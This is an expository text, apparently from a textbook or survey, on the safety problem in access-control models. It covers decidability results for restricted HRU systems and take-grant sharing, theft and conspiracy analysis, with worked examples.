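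The proof also relies on commands that test for several rights at once. Each command makes three tests. Two check the machine's state and the symbol it is reading, which together determine its next move, and the third finds the neighbouring cell or the end of the tape. IREAD, the command for indirect reading, already made two tests in different cells of the access matrix.

Lastly, each command makes several changes in one indivisible step. LEFT and RIGHT each make four changes, and EXTEND makes nine. If a user could run EXTEND's operations separately, they could create a subject without linking it to the tape, or enter a new state without deleting the old one. Sam's CREATE command likewise creates a file and makes him its owner in one step. Harrison and colleagues proved in the same paper that safety is decidable if every command makes only one change.

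The construction uses only part of the HRU model. It never destroys subjects or objects, every object is a subject, and each command needs only two parameters. It deletes rights whenever the head moves or a symbol changes, but deletion is not essential. Denning reports that Harrison and Ruzzo proved in 1978 that safety is undecidable even for monotonic systems, whose commands can only create subjects and objects and enter rights.

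## Restricted access-matrix systems where safety can be decided

Safety is decidable if every command makes only one change to the matrix, or if no command can create subjects or objects. It is also decidable if each command has only one test, at least when no command destroys subjects or objects. Banning deletion alone does not make safety decidable.

### One change per command

Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is decidable for mono-operational systems, in which each command makes a single change. They showed that if a right can leak at all, it can leak within a fairly short sequence of commands whose maximum length is known, so a search can stop at that length.

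The first step was to drop deletions. Commands cannot test whether a right is absent, so deleting a right never makes a later test succeed. A leaking sequence should therefore work just as well without its delete and destroy commands.

Most creations can also be removed. A command that creates a subject cannot also give it rights, because that would take a second operation. Every new subject therefore starts with an empty row and column, and the tests in commands distinguish subjects only by their rights. Suppose a leak uses two new subjects, Kim and Lee. If the same commands run with Kim in Lee's place, Kim collects the rights of both and passes every test that either would have passed. The leak still occurs, because Kim's cells are empty until some command enters the leaked right there. One new subject can therefore replace any number of them. The argument fails for the EXTEND command of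 the Turing machine proof, which creates a subject and links it to one particular neighbour in the same step.

What remains is a list of enter commands, each of which puts a right into a cell that lacks it. With g rights, |S| subjects and |O| objects, plus one new subject, the longest such list has

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

steps, where the final 1 is for the creation. The matrix of Sam, Joe, Code and Data has two subjects and four objects. With three rights, the formula gives 3 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 46. If no sequence of up to 46 commands leads to a state from which the right can leak, the right can never leak.

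An algorithm can avoid trying all these sequences because nothing has to be deleted. It can run every enter command that adds a right, and create one new subject and one new file if the commands allow it, until no command adds anything more. In each round it tries every command with every choice of names, which means a million choices for a command with three parameters in a matrix with 100 objects. A fixed set of commands has a fixed number of parameters, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the matrix.

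The problem is harder if the commands are part of the input, because they can then have any number of parameters. Harrison and colleagues showed this with the clique problem. A clique is a set of points in a graph that are all joined to one another, and deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete. To turn this into a safety question, make each point a subject and enter the right "edge" wherever two points are joined. For a clique of four, the system needs only one command:

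```
command CLIQUE(X1, X2, X3, X4)
    if    edge in (X1, X2) and edge in (X1, X3) and edge in (X1, X4)
          and edge in (X2, X3) and edge in (X2, X4) and edge in (X3, X4)
    then  enter alarm into (X1, X1)
end
```

No point has an edge to itself, so the four names must differ, and the right alarm can leak if and only if the graph has a clique of four. For a clique of 20, the command has 20 parameters and 190 tests, and there are 10⁴⁰ ways to fill the parameters from a graph with 100 points.

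Deciding whether a mono-operational system is unsafe is therefore at least as hard as the clique problem. It is also in NP, because a short leaking sequence is a proof that can be checked quickly. Aaronson (2026) reports that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis solves 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. This is less than exponential but more than polynomial.

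An analyst who finds a leak in a mono-operational system can show it in a few dozen steps. But Harrison and colleagues thought that probably no proof system guarantees a short proof of safety for every safe mono-operational system.

### Repairs to the 1976 proof

Dropping deletions is a mistake under leak-safety, so the corrected proof by Tripunitara and Li keeps the deletions that matter. It distinguishes five cases, according to the first create command in the shortest leaking sequence. For three rights, two subjects and four objects, the limits are:

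| First create command | Longest sequence before the leak |
|---|---|
| none | 46 |
| creates a subject with a new name | 47 |
| re-creates a subject that existed at the start | 68 |
| creates a non-subject object with a new name | 81 |
| re-creates a non-subject object that existed at the start | 88 |

The formula for the last case is

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 2) + 4 + g(2|S| + |O| + 2)

The first term allows for 54 entries in an enlarged matrix. The 4 counts the steps needed to destroy and re-create one object and one subject, and the last term allows 30 steps to re-enter the rights lost with them. The limit is almost twice the old one but still polynomial, so the problem is in NP after all.

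The 1976 limit holds for simple-safety, but the paper's search procedure has another flaw, which affects both definitions. It allows a creation only as the first command. One counterexample is a system with three commands and one subject, which holds r over itself. The first command enters q into any subject's own cell, the second creates a subject if some subject has q over itself, and the third enters r into any subject's own cell. The right r can spread to a new subject, but only if the first command runs before the second. The procedure never tests this order, so it wrongly finds the system safe. Allowing the creation at any point fixes this without lengthening the sequence.

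### Ownership and attributes

Few real systems are mono-operational. Harrison and colleagues called the class "not terribly realistic", and their own simplest example falls outside it because its CREATE command performs two operations, creating a file and making the user its owner.

Splitting CREATE into two commands does not work. After the first command, the new file has an empty column, and the second has to give own to the process that made the file. But the matrix does not record which process that was. A command also cannot test that the file has no owner, so any process able to claim a new file could also claim Sam's old files.

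The restriction fits better where administrators change one assignment at a time. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Next Generation Access Control, an American national standard that grants access through attributes such as "student" or "confidential". The protection state is a graph. A user has a right over a resource if a path leads from the user through user attributes, across an arrow labelled with that right, then through resource attributes to the resource. Each command adds or removes one point or arrow, drawn from a finite set.

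Unlike HRU commands, these commands can test for absence. For example, a rule may let a user become a teacher only if the user is not a student, so removing an attribute can make new access possible. Tan and colleagues call a system safe if no sequence of commands gives any user any new access, and they proved that deciding whether a system is unsafe is NP-complete in this model too.

They also gave an algorithm that avoids checking every combination of arrows. It first lists the pairs of arrows that the rules do not allow together. It then goes through every set of compatible arrows that cannot be made larger and looks for a new access path in each. It can skip smaller sets because adding arrows never breaks a path. For this second step they assume, among other things, that any point or arrow can be removed at any time.

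With n possible arrows there are at most 3^(n/3) such sets, compared with 2ⁿ combinations. For 30 arrows that is 59,049 instead of more than a billion. The worst case occurs when the incompatible arrows form separate groups of three, as they do when each user can be only one of teacher, student and staff. Ordinary policies therefore bring the algorithm close to its worst case. Tan and colleagues left tests on realistic data to future work.

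### No new subjects or objects

If no command can create subjects or objects, safety is decidable however many tests and changes the commands make, because the matrix can take only finitely many forms. With two subjects and four objects, the matrix has eight cells. Each of three rights can be present or absent in each cell, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible matrices.

Harrison and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm needs little memory, because it can follow a sequence of commands while storing only the current matrix and a step counter. (To do this it has to guess the next command at each step, but a standard theorem shows how to replace guessing with a systematic search in roughly the square of the memory.)

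To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman adapted their Turing machine construction. Simulating a machine that uses only a limited stretch of tape does not require EXTEND, because the starting matrix can contain a subject for every cell of that stretch. The LEFT and RIGHT commands then simulate the machine's moves. Fixing the commands in advance makes the problem easy for mono-operational systems but not for these, because a single machine can solve a PSPACE-complete problem, with its input placed in the starting matrix.

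A leak in such a system may also take a very long sequence of commands. For example, a machine that counts in binary on 40 tape cells and halts when it runs out of numbers first passes through 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, numbers. The corresponding protection system has only about 40 subjects, but its shortest leaking sequence has more than a trillion commands.

The length comes from deletion, which lets the system reuse the same cells. If commands can neither create nor delete, every useful step adds a right that stays, so the small matrix with 24 possible entries can change at most 24 times. Detecting a leak is then NP-complete, since the clique example uses neither creation nor deletion, but it takes polynomial time for a fixed set of commands.

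Every real computer has a limit on how many files and processes it can hold, so in principle safety can be decided for every real system. Harrison and colleagues warned that the limit does not make safety easy to decide. An analyst could assume a much lower limit, such as ten new files, but a proof of safety under that limit would not rule out a leak that needs an eleventh.

### No deletion

*Monotonic Protection Systems* (Harrison and Ruzzo, 1978) proves that safety is undecidable for monotonic systems. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, in which strings only grow, because without deletion the Turing machine construction would fill the matrix with old head positions.

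The problem starts with a set of tiles, each with one word on top and another at the bottom. The question is whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. No algorithm answers this for every set of tiles. An easy case has two tiles:

| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | x | yx |
| **Bottom** | xy | x |

Tile 1 followed by tile 2 is a solution, since both strings are xyx.

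One way to turn this into a protection system is to make every letter a subject and to give each letter the right "prev" over the letter before it. At the start there are two subjects, T and B, which mark the beginnings of the top and bottom strings. T has the rights "start" and "link" over B. The right "link" joins the current ends of the two strings, and each tile has a command that extends both:

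```
command PLACE_1(top, bottom, t, b1, b2)
    if    link in (top, bottom)
    then  create subject t
          create subject b1
          create subject b2
          enter x into (t, t)
          enter x into (b1, b1)
          enter y into (b2, b2)
          enter prev into (t, top)
          enter prev into (b1, bottom)
          enter prev into (b2, b1)
          enter link into (t, b2)
          enter match into (t, b2)
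end
```

Other commands compare the strings from the end backwards. The right "match" between two letters means that everything after them agrees. For the letter x:

```
command COMPARE_x(t, b, t_before, b_before)
    if    match in (t, b) and x in (t, t) and x in (b, b)
          and prev in (t, t_before) and prev in (b, b_before)
    then  enter match into (t_before, b_before)
end
```

A last command enters alarm if two subjects have both match and start between them. In the example, placing tile 1 and then tile 2 creates three new subjects on each side. COMPARE_x moves match from the third pair of letters to the second, COMPARE_y moves it to the first, and COMPARE_x moves it to T and B. Both strings end at the same step, so they are equal, and the last command leaks alarm.

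Users can extend the same row in several ways, and all the old rights remain. This does not affect the result, because each letter has prev over only one earlier subject, so its history never changes, and link joins two letters only if they end the same row of tiles. Alarm can therefore leak if and only if the tiles have a solution.

Tripunitara and Li remark that monotonic systems seem to have little practical use, since real systems revoke rights and remove accounts. But an analyst can make a real system monotonic by removing every delete and destroy operation. Under simple-safety, the result is an over-approximation. If the monotonic version is safe, so is the original, because deletions never help a command pass its tests. However, the monotonic version can be unsafe when the original is safe. For example, a command that transfers ownership from Sam to Joe would leave both as owners,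 which might cause a false alarm.

### One test or two

COMPARE_x makes five tests, but four smaller commands with two tests each can replace it. Each enters an intermediate right for the next one to find:

| Tests | Right entered |
|---|---|
| match in (t, b), x in (t, t) | top_x in (t, b) |
| top_x in (t, b), x in (b, b) | same in (t, b) |
| same in (t, b), prev in (t, t_before) | half in (t_before, b) |
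| half in (t_before, b), prev in (b, b_before) | match in (t_before, b_before) |

Other commands can run in between without affecting the result, because the intermediate rights record facts about letters that never change. No other command in the system needs more than two tests. Harrison and Ruzzo thus showed that safety is undecidable even for monotonic systems that are bi-conditional, meaning that each command makes at most two tests.

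Harrison and Ruzzo found that safety in monotonic systems becomes decidable when each command has at most one test. A single test cannot connect two facts, such as the letter in a cell and that cell's place in the string. Suppose nobody holds the target right at the start. Each command in a leaking sequence then depends on at most one right that an earlier command entered, so a single chain of causes leads to the leak. A command with one test can use a right in one cell just as well as the same right in another, except that it may matter whether the cell concerns a subject's right over itself, over another subject or over some other object. If the same right appears twice in the same kind of cell, the steps in between are unnecessary. The number of rights therefore limits the length of the chain.

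Harrison and Ruzzo extended this result to mono-conditional systems that also delete rights, provided that they never destroy subjects or objects. The extended result covers the system of Sam and Joe. CREATE makes no tests and CONFER makes one. REMOVE makes two, but according to the 1976 paper the second is unnecessary because deleting an absent right has no effect. Safety is therefore decidable for simple sharing controlled by owners, even with unlimited new files and several changes per command.

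Slightly richer rules do not fit this restriction because they need two tests. Examples are indirect reading and a rule that lets owners share only the rights they hold themselves. Any rule that lets a subject act through another subject must also use two tests to connect two cells.

### Heuristic searches for leaks

A system outside these classes may still have a fast algorithm for deciding safety. Li and Tripunitara, for example, found a cubic-time algorithm for the Graham–Denning scheme. Restricting the types of subjects and objects can also make safety decidable in other systems. Where no such method applies, an analyst can still search for leaks, and the practical problem is deciding which commands to try first.

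*Command Dependencies in Heuristic Safety Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor and Rabe, 2019) describes how the DEPSEARCH algorithm chooses which commands to run. It builds a graph of the commands, with an arrow from one command to another if the first enters a right that the second tests for. It adds a starting point that supplies all the rights already in the matrix and an end point that tests for the target right. It then runs the commands along paths from start to end and checks for a leak. If a command's tests fail, the algorithm tries another path from the last state it reached, since the steps already taken may help later.

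If the target right in Sam's system is write, only CREATE and CONFER_write lie on paths to the end point. The search can ignore the other five commands because none of them enters a right that leads to write.

The method assumes that commands name fixed rights, as HRU commands do. In a model of SELinux, a security system for Linux, commands also test variables whose values are known only when the command runs. The arrows then show only possible dependencies, and the number of paths grows. Amthor and Rabe extended the algorithm to handle these cases.

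After choosing a command, one must still choose its parameters, and a command with three parameters can be called in a billion ways in a matrix with 1,000 objects. Schlegel and Kühnhauser, in *Exploiting Hot Spots in Heuristic Safety Analysis of Dynamic Access Control Models*, narrowed this choice to what they call hot spots, aiming to handle states larger than those of current real-world policies. Fischer and Kühnhauser (2010), in *Efficient Algorithmic Safety Analysis of HRU Security Models*, instead split a model into smaller ones, analysed each separately and recombined the results.

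### The restrictions compared

| Restriction | Difficulty of deciding safety | Fit with real systems |
|---|---|---|
| none | undecidable | covers almost all |
| one change per command | detecting a leak is NP-complete; polynomial for fixed commands | poor, since a creator cannot become the owner in the same step |
| no creation | PSPACE-complete | only with a fixed limit on objects |
| no creation or deletion | detecting a leak is NP-complete; polynomial for fixed commands | only with a fixed limit and no revocation |
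| no deletion | undecidable | poor, but useful as an over-approximation |
| no deletion, at most two tests | undecidable | the same |
| at most one test, nothing destroyed | decidable | simple sharing by owners, but not indirect access |

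## The take-grant model and its linear-time test for sharing

A rule that lets one subject act through another must make two tests, and Harrison and Ruzzo showed that two tests per command can be enough to make safety undecidable. The take-grant model has two such rules and sets no limit on new subjects and objects, yet an algorithm can decide its safety question in time proportional to the size of the protection state. Jones and colleagues introduced the model because simple protection rules can interact in complex ways, so informal arguments overlook details that an attacker can exploit. Lipton and Snyder (1977) continued the work in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

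### The four rules

The model represents a protection state as a protection graph, a diagram of points (vertices) and labelled arrows (edges) like the one for Sam, Joe and their files. No arrow leads from a point to itself. Two rights, take (t) and grant (g), have a built-in meaning. All others, such as read and write, are only labels.

An object that is not a subject is passive, so it never takes a step. But it can hold rights over other things, unlike the files in Sam's system. For example, a directory holds the entries through which a process reaches the files inside.

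In the four rules, x is always a subject, and x, y and z are different points:

- **Take:** if x has t over y, and y has some right over z, x may give itself that right over z.
- **Grant:** if x has g over y, and x has some right over z, x may give y that right over z.
- **Create:** x may add a new subject or passive object and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x may delete any of its own rights over y.

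Denning gives the example of a process, P1, that adds a new file to a directory, D11. P1 has t over the top directory D, which has t over the directory D1, which has g over D11. Four steps are enough:

```
P1 creates (read, write to new object) F7
P1 takes (t to D1) from D
P1 takes (g to D11) from D1
P1 grants (read, write to F7) to D11
```

Taking from a directory corresponds to reading its entries, and granting to it corresponds to writing a new entry. Snyder notes that an earlier version of the model named these two rights "read" and "write", and had a fifth rule, "call", which later papers dropped.

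### Passing a right backwards

If Joe has t over Sam, Joe can take Sam's rights, but no single rule lets Sam get Joe's. They can still manage it together. Suppose Joe can read Data and wants Sam to be able to read it too:

```
Sam creates (t, g to new object) Box
Joe takes (g to Box) from Sam
Joe grants (read to Data) to Box
Sam takes (read to Data) from Box
```

A grant arrow also works in both directions. If Sam has g over Joe, and Joe can read Data, only the second step changes:

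```
Sam creates (t, g to new object) Box
Sam grants (g to Box) to Joe
Joe grants (read to Data) to Box
Sam takes (read to Data) from Box
```

Both times, Sam makes a box that he can take rights from and lets Joe put rights into it. In his 1988 technical report *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop states the two results as lemmas and concludes that between cooperating subjects, neither the direction of an arrow nor its label matters, as long as the label includes t or g.

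The trick depends on the create rule. In the second case, nobody could gain any right without a new box, because Sam's only right is g over Joe, which he cannot usefully give to anyone, and Joe has neither t nor g over anything. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, give another example where a subject can obtain a grant right only by first creating an object.

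### Islands, bridges and spans

The safety question for this model is called can-share. The statement can-share(a, p, q, G) is true if some sequence of steps starting from the graph G gives p the right a over q. If p does not have the right at the start, this is the negation of (s, o, r)-simple-safety, the version of safety for one subject, one object and one right, except that here p may also be passive. Can-share assumes that all subjects cooperate, whereas a related question about theft assumes that the right's owners refuse to grant it.

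Rights can travel only along arrows whose label includes t or g. A tg-path is a sequence of points, each joined to the next by such an arrow in either direction. An island is a group of subjects joined by tg-paths that pass only through subjects, and it includes every subject that can be reached in this way. By the two lemmas, every subject on an island can acquire any right that another subject on it holds.

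Between islands there are passive objects, which cannot cooperate, so the directions and labels of the arrows matter. In the notation below, t→ is a take arrow that points forwards along the path and t← is one that points backwards. The same goes for g. A star means any number of such arrows, including none. A bridge is a tg-path between two subjects, with only passive objects in between, that has one of four patterns:

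| Pattern from u to w | What the two subjects can do |
|---|---|
| t→* | u can obtain t over w |
| t←* | w can obtain t over u |
| t→* g→ t←* | u can grant to a point from which w can take |
| t→* g← t←* | w can grant to a point from which u can take |

A subject follows a chain of take arrows one arrow at a time. If u has t over v, and v has t over w, then u takes (t to w) from v. In the last two patterns, the middle point may be u or w itself if there are no take arrows on that side.

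The third pattern lets u send rights to w through a passive object m. To let w send rights to u, u creates a box over which it holds t and g, and grants m the right g over the box. Then w takes that right from m and uses it to put its rights into the box, where u can take them.

Other patterns are not bridges. For example, two subjects that can only take from a passive object cannot share rights through it, because neither can put anything into it. The same is true when both can only grant to the object, since neither can get anything out. Only six of the sixteen ways to join two subjects through one passive object, using a single t or g arrow on each side, are bridges.

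The ends of the route may also be passive objects. A subject terminally spans to a point if a path of the form t→* leads from the subject to the point, which lets the subject take any right the point holds. A subject initially spans to a point if a path of the form t→* g→ leads from the subject to the point, which lets the subject give the point any right the subject has. In Denning's example, P1 initially spans to D11.

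These paths must be allowed to visit the same point twice. Suppose u and w both have t over a directory D, which has t and g over a subdirectory E. Then w can take g over E from D and grant a right to E, and u can take t over E from D and use it to take that right from E. The path u–D–E–D–w has the pattern t→ t→ g← t←, which is a bridge, but the only path that repeats no point, u–D–w, has the pattern t→ t←, which is not. Snyder's definition allows the repeated point, but Bishop and UC Davis' *Lecture 2, April 1* (2026) require all the points to be distinct, and under that requirement the theorem below would wrongly rule out sharing in this graph.

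### The theorem and its proof

If p does not already have the right a over q, it can obtain it if and only if the starting graph meets four conditions:

1. Some point s has a over q.
2. Some subject p' is p itself or initially spans to p.
3. Some subject s' is s itself or terminally spans to s.
4. A chain of islands, each joined to the next by a bridge, leads from the island of p' to the island of s'. The chain may consist of a single island.

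If the conditions hold, the subjects can transfer the right in steps. First, s' uses the take rights along the terminal span to take a over q from s. The subjects then pass the right from island to island, using the two lemmas and the bridges, until p' has it. If p is passive, p' obtains g over p and grants p the right.

The other half of the proof must show that no sequence of steps can share the right unless the conditions hold. Bishop proves this by induction on the number of steps, leaving out removals because they never make a later step possible. Apart from create, which only adds arrows to new points, every rule that adds a right over a point copies it from a point that already has it. Some point must therefore have had the right a over q at the start, which is condition 1.

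Now suppose the theorem is true for all shorter sequences, and the last step is "p takes (a to q) from z". Just before this step, p had t over z, and z had a over q. Since shorter sequences produced both of these rights, the theorem applies to each. Suppose that z is passive and was in the starting graph:

- Because p could get t over z, a chain of islands and bridges leads from p to some subject m that terminally spans to z.
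- Because z could get a over q, another chain leads from some subject n that initially spans to z to a suitable s'. (If z had the right from the start, m can serve as s'.)

The path from m through z to n has the pattern t→* g← t←*. It is a bridge or, if it passes through other subjects, a sequence of bridges and steps within islands. The two chains therefore join into one from p to s'. If z is a subject, it can serve as n. The argument is similar if the last step is a grant.

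### Why unlimited creation does no harm

The remaining case is that z did not exist at the start. A new point holds no rights, and the only arrow leading to it comes from its creator. If all the create steps come first, everything a subject creates, directly or through its creations, is connected to the starting graph only through that subject. A path that enters this new part can leave it only through the same subject, so creation never joins two islands that had no connection before.

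For this reason, the proof can substitute the original subject for everything descended from it. Bishop and Snyder call this subject the "father" of the new points and use the same substitution to analyse information flow. A transfer may require new points, but the starting graph alone determines whether the transfer is possible.

In the HRU model, unlimited creation supplied the tape of a Turing machine, and take-grant subjects can also build a tape-like structure. Snyder proved that a single subject can build any finite protection graph in which at least one subject has no incoming arrows. The subject creates all the other points, grants them their rights over one another, and removes any surplus rights of its own.

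The take-grant rules cannot run a machine on such a tape, however. They check only for t, g and the right being copied, and they copy every right in the same way. A label that stands for a tape symbol therefore cannot determine the next step, although it did in the LEFT and RIGHT commands of the Turing machine proof.

### A search in linear time

The theorem reduces an endless set of possible futures to one search through the starting graph. Listing all the bridges first would be too slow, because a single passive object can connect very many pairs of subjects. If 1,000 subjects all have t and g over the same directory, it provides bridges between 499,500 pairs. The following method avoids the list:

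1. Find every point that has a over q. If p is one of them, the answer is yes. If there are none, the answer is no.
2. From these points, follow take arrows backwards as far as possible. All the subjects found, including any in step 1, are possible choices for s'.
3. If p is a subject, start the main search at p. If p is passive, start it at every subject that initially spans to p, which a backward search from p can find.
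4. From each subject reached, follow every t and g arrow in both directions. If the next point is a passive object, mark it "early" if the arrow was t→ and "late" otherwise.
5. From a passive object marked "early", follow t→ arrows and mark any passive object at the other end "early". Also follow g arrows in both directions and mark any passive object there "late".
6. From a passive object marked "late", follow only t← arrows and mark any passive object at the other end "late".
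7. Whenever the search reaches a new subject, continue from it as in step 4. Answer yes on reaching a possible s', and no if there is nothing left to follow.

The search uses the marks to keep track of the four bridge patterns. An object is "early" if the path from the last subject has used only t→ arrows, so a grant arrow may still follow, and "late" if only t← arrows may follow. When the search reaches a subject, it has completed a bridge or a step within an island and can start another.

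The search processes each subject once and each passive object at most twice, once for each mark. It therefore examines each arrow only a fixed number of times, and the backward searches in steps 2 and 3 take no more work. The total running time is at most proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows. Snyder states the same bound for the original algorithm, which Denning describes as a depth-first search.

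An analyst may want to know who could get a certain right over what, without having a particular p and q in mind. Denning points out that testing the pairs of points in the starting graph is enough. If one test takes time proportional to the number of points, n, testing all the pairs takes time proportional to n³.

### An example with nine points

Suppose that p, u, w, y and s' are subjects, and v, x, s and q are passive objects, with these arrows:

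```
p --g--> u --t--> v --t--> w <--t-- x <--t-- y --g--> s' --t--> s --a--> q
```

The point p can obtain the right a over q because all four conditions hold. Only s has a over q, and s' terminally spans to s. The point p serves as its own p'. The islands are {p, u}, {w} and {y, s'}. The path from u through v to w has the pattern t→ t→, and the path from w through x to y has the pattern t← t←, so both are bridges.

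The proof also shows how to carry out the transfer:

```
 1. s' takes (a to q) from s
 2. y creates (t, g to new object) Box1
 3. y grants (g to Box1) to s'
 4. s' grants (a to q) to Box1
 5. y takes (a to q) from Box1
 6. y takes (t to w) from x
 7. w creates (t, g to new object) Box2
 8. y takes (g to Box2) from w
 9. y grants (a to q) to Box2
10. w takes (a to q) from Box2
11. u takes (t to w) from v
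12. u takes (a to q) from w
13. p creates (t, g to new object) Box3
14. p grants (g to Box3) to u
15. u grants (a to q) to Box3
16. p takes (a to q) from Box3
```

The right has to move backwards along an arrow three times, from s' to y, from y to w and from u to p, and each time the subjects need a new object. Bishop and Snyder use a similar graph with several arrows changed, where the transfer takes seven steps and requires no new objects.

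Now reverse the arrow between u and v, so that v has t over both of its neighbours:

```
p --g--> u <--t-- v --t--> w <--t-- x <--t-- y --g--> s' --t--> s --a--> q
```

The first ten steps still work, so w can obtain a over q. But the path from u to w now has the pattern t← t→, which is not a bridge, so p can never obtain the right. The search from p reaches u, marks v "late" and then looks for a vertex that has t over v. No vertex has any right over v, and no rule can add one, because there is none to copy. The two take rights that v holds are therefore useless, since v cannot act and no subject can take them from it.

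If v is a subject, it can use its rights itself, and p, u, v and w form a single island. After step 10, v takes (a to q) from w. It then passes the right backwards to u in four steps, using a box that u creates, and u passes it on to p as before. The whole transfer takes 19 steps.

The answer can thus depend on whether the analyst draws a component as a subject or as a passive object, and the right choice is not always obvious. Bishop and Snyder give the example of a load module, a file of program code, which an analyst might call active because it can move information when it runs, or passive if it is known to be secure. They leave the choice to whoever applies the model. Treating doubtful cases as subjects is the cautious option, because it allows more steps and rules out none. The test may then report sharing that is not actually possible, but a negative answer is still reliable.

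### The rules as HRU commands

The take-grant rules can also be written in the notation of Harrison and colleagues, with a separate command for each right:

```
command TAKE_read(x, y, z)
    if    take in (x, y) and read in (y, z)
    then  enter read into (x, z)
end

command GRANT_read(x, y, z)
    if    grant in (x, y) and read in (x, z)
    then  enter read into (y, z)
end

command CREATE_take(x, new)
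    create subject new
    enter take into (x, new)
end
```

A command that gives the creator both take and grant needs a third operation. REMOVE deletes one right.

These versions work for graphs that contain only subjects. In the HRU model, passive objects cannot hold rights because they have no row in the access matrix. To represent a point like v, a designer can give it a row and put an extra right, "active", in every genuine subject's cell for itself. Each command must then test whether x is active, and a command that creates a genuine subject must also enter "active" in that subject's cell.

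The take-grant model is neither mono-conditional nor mono-operational, because take and grant each make at least two tests and create makes at least two changes. Without REMOVE, which never helps anyone gain a right, the model is monotonic, and if all the points are subjects, none of its commands makes more than two tests. The model is thus an easy case within the monotonic, bi-conditional class, for which safety is undecidable in general.

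Bishop gives a different explanation: the take-grant rules "make the model mono-operational", and he points out that safety is decidable for every such system. Take, grant and remove are mono-operational if they handle one right at a time, but create is not. Splitting create into two commands does not help, for the same reason as with Sam's files.

The 1976 proof for mono-operational systems does not work here either, because it replaces all new subjects with a single one. In the graph with the reversed arrow, u and w can each create a box. If both boxes were the same, w could put the right a over q into it and u could take that right out, which the theorem shows is impossible.

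Denning gives part of the reason safety is easier to decide in the take-grant model than in HRU. She writes that HRU commands are unconstrained, whereas take-grant rules pass rights only along tg-paths. The starting graph also fixes which points can exchange rights, and new points and other rights cannot change this, so safety depends on which points are connected. Sandhu showed that take-grant models also fall within the efficiently decidable cases of the more general Schematic Protection Model.

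The simple rules also limit what an analyst can learn from the test. In Sam's system, Joe could read Data but not pass the right on. A take-grant subject can pass on any right it has to anyone it has g over, so Denning omits from the graph any rights that nobody can transfer. In one of her examples, every process may grant rights over its own files to every other process, so a grant arrow connects each pair of processes. All the processes then form one island, and can-share is true for every process and every right in the graph that any of them holds.

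## Theft, conspiracy and information flow in take-grant systems

Can-share counts a right as obtainable even if getting it requires the owner to grant it. An owner who does not intend to grant the right needs to know whether others could get it anyway.

### Theft

Snyder defined can-steal to answer this. The statement can-steal(a, p, q, G) is true if

- p does not have the right a over q in the starting graph G,
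- some sequence of steps gives p that right, and
- no point that has a over q in G grants it to anyone during that sequence.

This definition keeps the owners in the graph and bars them from only one kind of step, while everyone else cooperates fully. The 1976 paper had instead proposed deleting trusted subjects from the matrix.

Suppose Sam can read Data and has the grant right (g) over Joe, and the graph has no other arrows. Joe can obtain the right to read Data if Sam grants it, but he cannot steal it. If Joe instead has the take right (t) over Sam, he can steal the right to read by taking it while Sam does nothing.

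According to Snyder's theorem, p can steal the right a over q if and only if p does not have it at the start and two conditions hold:

1. Some subject is p itself or initially spans to p.
2. Some point s has a over q, and can-share(t, p, s, G) is true.

Theft requires a take right over an owner. The first step that gives anyone new the right a over q cannot be a grant, because only the original owners have the right then and they may not grant it. Create and remove never add arrows to an existing point, so the step must be a take, by a subject that has t over an owner. Such a subject can also take the owner's grant rights and then make any grant the owner refuses to make.

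Since the rules only copy rights over existing points, theft is impossible if nobody has t over any owner at the start.

An owner may still help a thief unintentionally. In an example like one of Snyder's, Sam can read Data and has the grant right over Joe and the take right over a folder. The folder has the take right over Sam, and Joe has no rights.

```
Sam grants (t to Folder) to Joe
Joe takes (t to Sam) from Folder
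Joe takes (read to Data) from Sam
```

This counts as theft because Sam never grants the right to read Data, even though it cannot happen without him. Snyder reasoned that an owner who gives away the right itself can hardly complain of theft, but one who shares a folder may have been duped. He thought a stricter definition, under which owners do nothing, would also be reasonable. Under that definition, Sam's graph would be free of theft, despite the danger of sharing the folder.

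The definition only bars owners from granting the right themselves, so a dishonest owner can get round it by using a surrogate. If Kim and Lee can both read Data and Kim has t over Lee, Kim can create a new subject and give it t over Lee. The new subject then takes the right to read Data from Lee and passes it to anyone Kim chooses. Snyder used this kind of surrogate in his proof.

### Counting the conspirators

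A transfer that needs one dishonest user is a more serious risk than one that needs fifty. Snyder measured the conspiracy behind a transfer by counting the subjects that take at least one step in it, and showed how to find the minimum number needed.

The calculation uses access sets. A subject's access set contains the subject and every point to which it initially or terminally spans, meaning those it can give rights to or take rights from on its own. For a transfer along a path from p to s, each pair of neighbouring points must be in the same acting subject's access set. Let k be the smallest number of access sets that cover the path in this way.

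Two subjects whose access sets overlap can pass a right through a shared point if one can grant the right to that point and the other can take it from there. If both can only take from the point, or both can only grant to it, the point has to act as well. Snyder calls such a point a tg-sink. On a path, a tg-sink has two incoming arrows that both carry only t or both carry only g. The end point p is also a sink if its only link to the path is a t arrow pointing at p, and so is s if its only link is a g arrow pointing at s. The minimum number of conspirators is k plus the number of sinks.

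Take the path with nine points from the previous section:

```
p --g--> u --t--> v --t--> w <--t-- x <--t-- y --g--> s' --t--> s --a--> q
```

| Subject | Access set |
|---|---|
| p | p, u |
| u | u, v, w |
| w | w |
| y | y, x, w, s' |
| s' | s', s |

The sets of p, u, y and s' cover the path from p to s, and no three sets do, so k is 4. The only sink is w, which has a t arrow coming in from each side. The minimum is therefore five, and all five subjects acted in the 16-step transfer.

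Now turn round the two arrows next to x:

```
p --g--> u --t--> v --t--> w --t--> x --t--> y --g--> s' --t--> s --a--> q
```

The access set of u now contains u, v, w, x, y and s', because u can follow the take arrows as far as y and then take y's grant right over s'. The access sets of p, u and s' cover the path, and there are no sinks, so three conspirators are enough. w and y need not know about the transfer.

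A larger graph may offer many routes, so Snyder's method finds the minimum number of conspirators by drawing a second graph with one point for each subject. It joins two subjects if their access sets share a point through which they can pass rights without that point acting. The minimum is the number of subjects on the shortest path between one that can supply p and one that can take from s. Filling in this graph takes about n² operations for n subjects.

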